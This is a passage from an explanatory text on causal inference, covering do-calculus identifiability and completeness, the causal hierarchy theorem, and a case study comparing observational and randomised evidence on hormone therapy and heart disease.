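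### The structure that blocks identification

In the cholestyramine trial, we can't complete the third step. Taking the drug and improvement are in the same group because they share a hidden common cause, but we need the factor for improvement alone. We can't sum over taking the drug, because taking the drug directly influences improvement. We also can't put the two in separate groups, because the hidden cause still links them.

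Shpitser and Pearl named the structure behind such failures a hedge. It consists of a smaller set of variables inside a larger one, with these properties:

- hidden causes link all the variables within each set;
- the larger set includes a variable that someone sets, while the smaller set includes none;
- within each set, arrows lead from every variable to the same final variables;
- those final variables are y itself or influence y by paths that avoid everything someone sets.

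In the cholestyramine trial's hedge, the smaller set contains only improvement, and the larger set also contains taking the drug. The coin models have the same hedge. Shpitser and Pearl proved that a hedge always makes an effect unidentifiable. Their proof uses pairs of models that extend the coin example to larger diagrams.

Tian and Pearl showed that a simpler test applies when only one variable, x, is set. The effect of x is identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes links x to any variable that it directly influences. This condition fails for taking the drug but holds for smoking, which directly influences only tar and shares no hidden cause with it.

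One of Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 results was wrong, although the algorithm was correct. The result stated that an effect is identifiable exactly when there is no hedge for it or for the effect of any smaller set of interventions. Shpitser's 2023 paper gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable but the effect of setting only one of them is not. The hedge for the single intervention depends on a path to y through the other variable, and setting that variable as well cuts the path. The corrected result is that the algorithm fails exactly when there is a hedge for the effect in question itself.

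An effect that isn't identifiable may become identifiable if researchers measure another variable. When the algorithm fails, it returns two parts of the diagram that contain the problem. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) shows how to use these parts to build a structure that must contain a hedge, which narrows down where another measurement could help.

### What it means for do-calculus to be complete

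Huang and Valtorta showed that every step of their algorithm follows from do-calculus and ordinary probability. Do-calculus is therefore complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable, some sequence of these rules turns it into an expression without do(x). If the algorithm reports failure, no such derivation exists.

Their proof also shows that the first rule, which lets us ignore an observation, is unnecessary, because we can replace the observation with an action by rule 2 and then ignore the action by rule 3.

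Completeness applies to the case where the researcher knows the diagram, has the joint distribution of all the measured variables, and assumes nothing about the form of the equations. An effect that is unidentifiable under these conditions may be identifiable if, for example, the relations are linear. Shpitser and Pearl proved a similar result for effects within subgroups in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. In *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs*, LaPlante and Perković (2025) give a complete algorithm for such effects when all the variables are measured but the data and background knowledge do not determine the direction of every arrow.

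### Three surveys that do-calculus cannot combine

Researchers often have several incomplete datasets rather than a complete one. Kivva and colleagues proved in November 2026 that do-calculus doesn't find every answer that such datasets determine.

Their example has four measured variables and a hidden one, U:

W ← X ← U → Z → T.

Suppose X is smoking, W is stained fingers, Z is drinking coffee, T is insomnia, and U is a hidden trait that affects both smoking and coffee drinking. One survey records smoking and coffee, a second records smoking and insomnia, and a third records coffee and stained fingers. We want to know how many people have both stained fingers and insomnia, but no survey recorded the two together.

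Suppose each of the four occurs in half of the population. Let r be the correlation between smoking and coffee, p the correlation between smoking and insomnia, and q the correlation between coffee and stained fingers. Correlations multiply along this chain, so p is r times the correlation between coffee and insomnia, and q is r times the correlation between smoking and stained fingers. The correlation between stained fingers and insomnia is the product of all three links, which is pq/r. If r is 0.2 and p and q are both 0.1, this correlation is 0.05, and 26.25% of people have both stained fingers and insomnia.

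If smoking and coffee are independent, then r, p and q are all zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. But stained fingers and insomnia are then independent too, and 25% of people have both. The three surveys therefore always fix the answer.

Do-calculus can't produce it, because its rules and those of probability combine the data only by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. So any derivation would end in a single fraction N/D that works in every case, where N and D are polynomials in r, p and q. The fraction would equal pq/r whenever r is not zero, so r × N = p × q × D. Because both sides are polynomials, they must also be equal when r is zero. Then p × q × D is zero for every p and q, so D must be zero. The fraction is therefore undefined when smoking and coffee are independent, which is one of the cases it had to cover.

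Kivva and colleagues' proof of identifiability also covers variables with more than two values. In the proof, the probabilities of W given X are unknowns in a set of linear equations. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, so the surveys don't always determine these probabilities. But every solution gives the same joint probability of W and T.

The failure matters little in this example, because it is easy to write a rule with one case for r = 0 and another for all other values. It matters more in research on combining datasets, where a failed search for a derivation no longer proves that the data cannot determine the answer. Kivva and colleagues also gave the first general definition of completeness and confirmed that the 2006 results satisfy it.

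### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these methods start from a causal diagram. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) asked what data could settle without one. They distinguished three levels of question:

1. What do we observe? For example, how many people who take a drug recover?
2. What happens if someone intervenes? How many would recover if everyone took it?
3. What would have happened otherwise? Would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

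Their causal hierarchy theorem states that answers at one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher level. The lower level settles the higher one for a given model if every other model that matches it on the lower level also matches it on the higher. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states formally that the models for which this holds have measure zero among all structural causal models, in the same sense that a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half.

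*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) strengthens "almost never" to "never" for the step from observing to setting. It shows that without assumptions, no model's observed distribution determines all of its interventional distributions. Even when x and y are independent, the observed distribution doesn't determine whether x has no effect on y or has an effect that is hidden, as in the first coin model.

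Even perfect experiments can fail to answer questions at the third level. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Every randomised trial would have the same result in both cases, but a patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered anyway in the first case and not in the second. Experiments can answer these questions in some cases, such as when nothing in the system is left to chance.

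The theorem makes Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" precise. Neither a larger dataset nor a more powerful learning algorithm can replace causal assumptions. Observational data are still useful, because "almost all models" refers to all mathematically possible models, including those that any doctor would reject. A diagram rules out most of them, and the kidney stone data are then enough to calculate an effect.

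### When an exact relation makes an effect identifiable

Exact relations made it harder to find a diagram from data because they violate stability, but they can help identify effects when the diagram is already known. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show that knowing that certain variables are exact functions of their direct causes can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, even if we don't know the functions.

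One of their examples of an exact relation is a letter grade, which depends on a student's average mark. Suppose a school offers tutoring more often to students with low grades, and a low grade also discourages students and makes them more likely to fail the next exam. Researchers want to know how tutoring affects the exam. They have the average marks, but the grades are missing and nobody remembers the cut-offs. The diagram has the arrows

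- average → grade;
- grade → tutoring and grade → exam;
- tutoring → exam.

The grade is a hidden common cause of tutoring and the exam result. If teachers could raise or lower grades based on their impression of a student, adjusting for the average would not be enough. For example, half of the students with an average of 70 might get a C and the other half a D. Suppose the school tutors 20% of those with a C and 80% of those with a D. With or without tutoring, 90% of the C students and 50% of the D students pass the exam. Tutoring has no effect, but among students with an average of 70, 58% of those with tutoring pass, compared with 82% of those without.

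If a student's average determines the grade, all students with an average of 70 have the same grade. Comparing students with the same average then removes the misleading difference, so ordinary adjustment for the average gives the effect of tutoring. The researchers don't need to know which grade a 70 earned.

Chen and Darwiche's general method removes the hidden grade from the diagram and draws arrows from its direct causes to its direct effects, here from the average to tutoring and from the average to the exam. The usual way of removing a hidden variable would also add a hidden link between tutoring and the exam, which would block identification. The method can omit this link because the grade contains no information beyond the average. The same reasoning applies in D-separation, where holding LDL and HDL fixed also fixes total cholesterol.

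The method can also reduce the number of variables researchers need to measure. If a variable they would normally adjust for is an exact function of other measured variables, they can sometimes leave it out of the study. This helps when the variable is private or expensive to measure.

The exact relation has to start from something researchers have measured. Chen and Darwiche prove that if every determined variable has at least one hidden direct cause, knowing about the exact relations doesn't change which effects are identifiable. This explains why structural equations don't make every effect identifiable. Each variable in them is an exact function of its direct causes and a disturbance, but nobody measures the disturbance.

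An exact relation can also violate positivity if it determines the treatment. If the school had tutored every student with a D and nobody else, no two students with the same average would differ in whether they were tutored.

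## Hormone therapy and heart disease: observational estimates tested by experiment

Heart disease becomes more common in women after menopause, when the ovaries make much less oestrogen. Doctors had long prescribed oestrogen for hot flushes. For women with a uterus, they added a second hormone, progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause uterine cancer. By the 1990s, many observational studies suggested that these hormones also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis in which women taking both hormones had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

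A large randomised trial then found that hormone therapy did not protect against heart disease. Many doctors had already acted on the observational estimates, which came before the trial. In the job-training study, by contrast, the researchers knew the experimental result when they made their front-door estimates.

### The nurses and the trial

In 1976, 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a questionnaire for the Nurses' Health Study, and they received another every two years. The women and their doctors decided who took hormones. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, found that women taking estrogen with progestin had 0.39 times the risk of heart disease of women taking no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational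 Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, included more women and up to 20 years of follow-up, and reported a smaller but still large reduction. They adjusted for age, weight, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol and several other variables. By the back-door criterion, this adjustment gives the correct causal effect if those variables block every back-door path between hormone use and heart disease.

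The Women's Health Initiative trial randomly assigned women aged 50 to 79 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. Its monitoring board recommended stopping in May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because the women on hormones had more breast cancer and more harm overall. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease (1.02 to 1.63), meaning that cases occurred among women on hormones at 1.29 times the rate in the placebo group. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) gave a final hazard ratio of 1.24.

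| | Nurses' Health Study (2000) | Women's Health Initiative trial (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70,533 | 16,608 |
| Who took hormones | Women who chose to | A random half |
| Follow-up | Up to 20 years | 5.6 years on average |
| Relative risk with both hormones | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85) | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |

The trial is strong evidence against a 36% reduction in risk among the women it studied, but only weak evidence of overall harm. Allowing for the board's repeated checks of the data widens the interval for the hazard ratio to between 0.97 and 1.60. Each year there were 39 cases per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo, a small absolute difference. The harm was clearest in the first year, when the hazard ratio was 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01). From the sixth year on, the ratio was 0.70 (0.42 to 1.14).

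Hormones also lowered LDL cholesterol by 12.7% and raised HDL by 7.3% relative to placebo. Anyone who judged the treatment by its effect on cholesterol would have expected it to protect the heart.

### Healthier women choosing hormones

Women who take hormone replacement therapy (HRT) may be healthier to begin with, which would create the back-door path HRT ← healthy habits → heart disease. Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, thought this "healthy HRT user" effect probably explained much of the gap.

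The nurses' data contain some evidence of confounding. After adjustment for age alone, current users of any hormone treatment had 0.54 times the risk of never-users. Also adjusting for the main risk factors raised the figure to 0.61, largely because users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. Each new set of variables moved the estimate towards 1, so unmeasured variables might move it further.

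Grodstein and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that all nurses have medical knowledge and access to care, so users and non-users should differ less among them than in the general population. They also repeated the analysis among women who saw a doctor regularly and among women with no risk factors for heart disease, and found almost the same results.

Nurses taking both hormones had 1.45 times the stroke risk of never-users (1.10 to 1.92), very close to the trial's 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85). Smoking and high blood pressure cause strokes as well as heart disease, so if healthier habits explained the whole gap between the observational and trial results for heart disease, hormones should have seemed to prevent strokes too. This suggests that something else was distorting the heart disease results.

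### Heart attacks missing from the first year

Many observational studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't. As *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains, most current users had already passed through the early period of higher risk before follow-up began. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were missing from the comparison.

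In an invented example, 40 women in each of two groups of 1,000 are vulnerable to heart attacks and the rest are not. Hormones cause extra heart attacks in the first year but have no effect after that. In the following years, half of the remaining vulnerable women in each group have a heart attack.

| | Women starting hormones | Women not starting |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the first year | 20 | 8 |
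| Heart attacks in later years | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

Over the whole period, women who start hormones have 1.25 times the heart attack risk of women who don't. A study that begins after the first year counts 10 heart attacks among 980 hormone users and 16 among 992 non-users, a relative risk of 0.63. Hormones seem to protect the heart in this study only because they have already harmed many of the vulnerable women. Getting through the first year without a heart attack is a common effect of hormones and vulnerability, so studying only the women who did so creates a misleading correlation, as holding birth weight fixed does in the birth-weight paradox.

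Researchers also misclassified some nurses who had just started hormones, because they used each woman's questionnaire answers to classify her as a user or non-user for the next two years. If a woman started hormones a month after returning her questionnaire and had a heart attack six months later, they counted the heart attack as a non-user's. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of use.

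This would also explain why the two studies agreed about strokes. In the trial, the stroke rate on hormones was 0.95 times the placebo rate in the first year and 1.72 times the placebo rate in the second. A study that missed the first year would therefore miss little of the effect on strokes.

However, missing early heart attacks can't account for most of the gap. Leaving the first year out of the trial's final figures lowers the ratio only from 1.24 to about 1.1, still far from 0.64.

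### Age and time since menopause

Nurses who took hormones usually started around menopause. The women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were more than ten years past menopause. According to the "timing hypothesis", oestrogen helps prevent disease in healthy arteries but can trigger heart attacks in women whose arteries are already diseased. If so, the results of both studies could be correct for the women they included.

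*Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* combines this trial with a parallel one of oestrogen alone. The hazard ratios for coronary heart disease were:

| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.16 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.58 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the result for recently menopausal women is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. Few women have heart attacks in their fifties, so even a trial of this size gives only an imprecise estimate of the effect in this group.

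### Analysing the nurses' data as a trial

In the debate over obesity, Hernán had objected that researchers often fail to specify which interventions they are comparing. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues applied the same principle to hormone therapy by describing the trial they would have liked to run on the nurses and then imitating it with the existing data. Epidemiologists now call this approach target trial emulation.

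The imitation worked as follows:

1. Treat the data as a sequence of small trials, each with its own starting date.
2. Include only women who would have been eligible for the real trial at that date.
3. Divide them into those who started taking both hormones and those who didn't.
4. Count heart disease from the start of treatment, keeping each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones.
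5. Adjust for differences between the groups at the starting date.

The fourth step imitates an intention-to-treat analysis, the standard analysis of a trial, which compares people by the treatment they were assigned to and not by what they took. The results for coronary heart disease were much closer to those of the trial:

| Period or group | Imitation with the nurses' data | Women's Health Initiative trial |
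|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | About 1.5 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |
| Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.89 |
| 10 years or more since menopause | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.22 (10–19 years), 1.71 (20 or more) |

(The trial's figure for the first two years comes from adding up its published yearly rates.)

The trial's overall estimate was 1.9 times the original estimate from the nurses' data (0.64), but only 1.3 times the imitation's estimate (0.96). On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the imitation removed about 60% of the difference overall and nearly all of it for the first two years. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain what remained, and the close match within groups supports this conclusion.

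Many women stopped taking hormones or started them later, so an intention-to-treat comparison understates the effect of taking them continuously. Hernán and colleagues also estimated that effect by no longer counting women once they changed treatment and giving more weight to similar women who didn't. The hazard ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66). A similar analysis of the trial, in which about 40% of the women had stopped taking their tablets, gave 2.36 (1.55 to 3.62).

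The Women's Health Initiative also ran an observational study alongside its trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* compares the two, using data from 53,054 women in the observational study. Adjusting for confounding and for how long women had taken hormones made the heart disease results similar. Some difference remained for stroke, which is a reason not to dismiss the healthy-user explanation completely.

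Both groups of researchers knew the trial's result before they began, so these reanalyses are weaker evidence than successful predictions would have been. The nurses' data alone would not have established early harm, because the interval for the first two years includes 1. Still, imitating the trial changed the estimate mainly by changing which women were compared and when follow-up started, without requiring adjustment for a new set of common causes.

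### Medical advice since the trial

Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002, and the US Food and Drug Administration soon required its strongest warning on hormone products. Later guidance distinguishes treating symptoms from preventing disease. In 2022, the Menopause Society advised that the benefits outweigh the risks for most healthy women with troublesome hot flushes who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause. That year, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against using the combined treatment to prevent chronic disease.

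In November 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia, and it approved the first revised labels in February 2026. The agency advised starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. Removing a warning based mainly on data from older women is defensible for younger ones. But officials also said hormones might reduce cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%, which is closer to the old observational estimates than to the trial's results.

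Treatments have also changed, and many women now use patches instead of tablets. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* uses Swedish national registers to imitate a series of trials. Women who started the usual oral treatments had 0.93 to 1.13 times the rate of cardiovascular disease of women who didn't, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patches showed no increase in risk either, but women who started tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had 1.52 times the rate. These results are reassuring about most treatments but don't show that any of them protects the heart.

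### Imitating 32 drug trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to measure how often observational studies go wrong, since one famous failure can't show that. It imitated many trials using the same method. In 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the results for 32 drug trials. For each trial, they searched American insurance records for patients who had started one of the drugs and met the trial's entry criteria as nearly as possible. They then matched similar patients who had started different drugs.

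| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 less close imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the trials' estimates and the imitations' | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.64 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.00 to 0.83 |
| Agreement on direction and statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

By another measure, 66% of the imitations gave an estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. If two flawless trials of equal size measured the same effect, the second trial's estimate would fall inside the first's interval only about 83% of the time, because of chance.

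An imitation matched its trial less closely when the insurance records couldn't reproduce part of the trial. Rachel Heyard and colleagues found in 2024 that three such differences explained most of the variation in agreement: treatments that began in hospital, trials that made patients stop their previous drugs, and drugs that took a long time to work. In these cases the trial and its imitation partly addressed different questions, as did the study of nurses and the hormone trial in older women.

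The results may overstate how accurate observational research is in general. The researchers chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with insurance records, and they separated the close imitations from the others only after seeing the results. Many of the comparisons were between two drugs for the same illness. People who start either drug have all gone to a doctor and accepted treatment, which removes much of the healthy-user effect. Comparing hormone users with women who take no hormones is harder. A correlation also depends on the range of effects in the sample, so including a few very effective drugs can raise it even if the errors stay the same size.

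A 2024 Cochrane review by Ingrid Toews and colleagues covers a wider range of treatments. Across 34 earlier reviews, estimates from trials and observational studies differed by a factor of 1.08 on average (1.01 to 1.15). Observational studies therefore have little overall tendency to err in one direction, but individual studies can still be badly wrong. If one estimate is 30% too high and another is 30% too low, the errors nearly cancel in the average.

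Comparing randomised and observational results within one group of people removes some of the differences between studies. Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015) did this in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*, using another Women's Health Initiative trial, in which 36,282 women took calcium and vitamin D or a placebo. Some women in the placebo group also took their own supplements. The researchers compared these women with the other women on placebo, as an observational study would, and found results close to the randomised ones for five of eight outcomes. The exceptions included heart attacks and strokes, for which the results still differed after most of the adjustments the researchers tried.

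### Whether experiments are special

In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines argues that experiments have no special logic, because another variable can stand in for an intervention, as colds did for an intervention on sneezing. To stand in for an intervention on x, the variable must be connected with x without being its effect, and must have no direct connection with y. He calls such a variable a "detectible instrument" because researchers can sometimes tell from the data that it meets these conditions.

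His example is a 1968 study of more than 10,000 school leavers in Wisconsin. Sex was independent of IQ, and it was independent of plans to go to college once parental encouragement was held fixed. By the same reasoning as in the sneezing example, these independences imply that encouragement causes college plans and that the two have no hidden common cause. If nobody had measured IQ, knowing that encouragement can't change a child's sex would be enough to reach the same conclusion.

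The hormone studies are compatible with this argument but also show its limits. The nurses' data contained no known variable of this kind, so the researchers had to assume that they had measured all the important common causes. In the trial, the researchers met the conditions by assigning treatment at random. The logical conditions may be the same in both kinds of study, but there is usually much stronger reason to believe that they hold in an experiment. The yeast study is a similar warning, because a third of its top predictions were wrong. Scheines says that the parallel is incomplete, and he sets statistical problems aside by assuming that researchers can identify every independence without error.

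Those statistical problems are the subject of Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*. They grant that researchers may have measured every common cause, so that the effect is identifiable, and argue that experiments are still special. (Robins and Scheines were not natural opponents. They had written the 2003 paper on uniform consistency together.)

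The argument is about each person's probability of receiving the treatment, known as the propensity score. Suppose a computer gives a drug to 80% of seriously ill patients and 20% of the others, at random. An analyst who knows these probabilities can count each seriously ill patient who got the drug as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each of the others who got it as 1/0.2 = 5. Of 100 seriously ill patients, about 80 get the drug and count as 100. Of 100 others, about 20 get it and also count as 100. The weighted average outcome is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average outcome if everyone took the drug. This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, works no matter how complicated the assignment rule is.

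In an observational study, the analyst has to estimate either these probabilities or how the outcome depends on the common causes. If a common cause varies continuously, such as exact blood pressure, no two people have the same value, so the analyst must assume that people with similar values are alike in other ways. Aronow and colleagues show that without some such assumption, no method can be uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error in every case.

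In one simulation, a single common cause varied from 0 to 1, and this range was divided into 100 times as many strips as there were people in the sample. The chance of receiving the treatment alternated between 10% and 90% from one strip to the next, and each person's chance of the outcome equalled their chance of treatment. The treatment had no effect. A method that couldn't distinguish neighbouring strips would find the outcome in 82% of treated people and 18% of untreated people, an apparent effect of 64 percentage points. Using the true treatment probabilities, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had a typical error of 2.8 points for 1,000 people and 0.3 points for 100,000.

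The nurses' data had a milder version of this problem. Leaving age aside, the categories that Grodstein and colleagues used for weight, smoking and the other main variables have 6,912 combinations, but the study recorded only 1,258 major coronary events. They could not compare hormone users with non-users within every combination, so they used a regression model, which assumes that the risk factors combine in a simple way.

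However, that assumption probably wasn't the main source of error. Hernán and colleagues also had to rely on statistical models, but their results came much closer to the trial's when they changed the comparison and the starting point. The RCT-DUPLICATE studies that closely imitated trials also used estimated probabilities, and they mostly agreed with those trials. Treatment decisions as erratic as those in the simulation may be rare in medicine.

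In *Enough?*, Dimmery and Munger (2025) accept the statistical argument but object that Aronow and colleagues rely on their own experience when they suggest that real treatment decisions are often complicated. Dimmery and Munger want researchers to collect evidence about how complicated these decisions usually are.

The guarantee for experiments can also be weak at realistic sample sizes. Aronow and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that is valid for a sample of any size, with no assumptions about how the outcome depends on other variables. For a trial the size of the Women's Health Initiative, with equal chances of either treatment, the interval for the risk of heart disease on hormones extends 2.1 percentage points either way. About 2.2% of the women on hormones and 1.8% of those on placebo developed heart disease, and a margin of 2.1 points is about five times too wide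 to detect that 0.4-point difference. The usual large-sample formula gives a margin of about 0.4 points for the difference. Researchers therefore rely on approximations in experiments too, although these are much safer than assuming that they have measured every common cause.

The guarantee also holds only if researchers learn everyone's outcome. Because so many women stopped taking their tablets, it applies only to the effect of being assigned hormones, as in the cholestyramine trial.

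The results of even a flawless trial apply directly only to the people, treatment and period it studied. Dimmery and Munger argue that extending them to other places, times or versions of the treatment requires assumptions that randomising patients does not justify. A woman of 51 considering a patch must make such assumptions to apply the results of a trial that tested tablets in women with an average age of 63.

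The hormone studies show that randomisation still has one advantage, which is that it requires researchers to decide who is eligible, what the treatment is and when follow-up begins. Researchers can make the same decisions in an observational study but don't have to, and for years they didn't make them in observational studies of hormones.

Researchers can get some of the statistical advantage of an experiment without running one. Many websites use algorithms that decide partly at random what each user sees. Aronow and colleagues recommend recording the probability of each decision so that later analysts don't have to estimate it. Dimmery and Munger add that outsiders would also need to know exactly what each treatment was and whether other rules had overridden the algorithm's choice.
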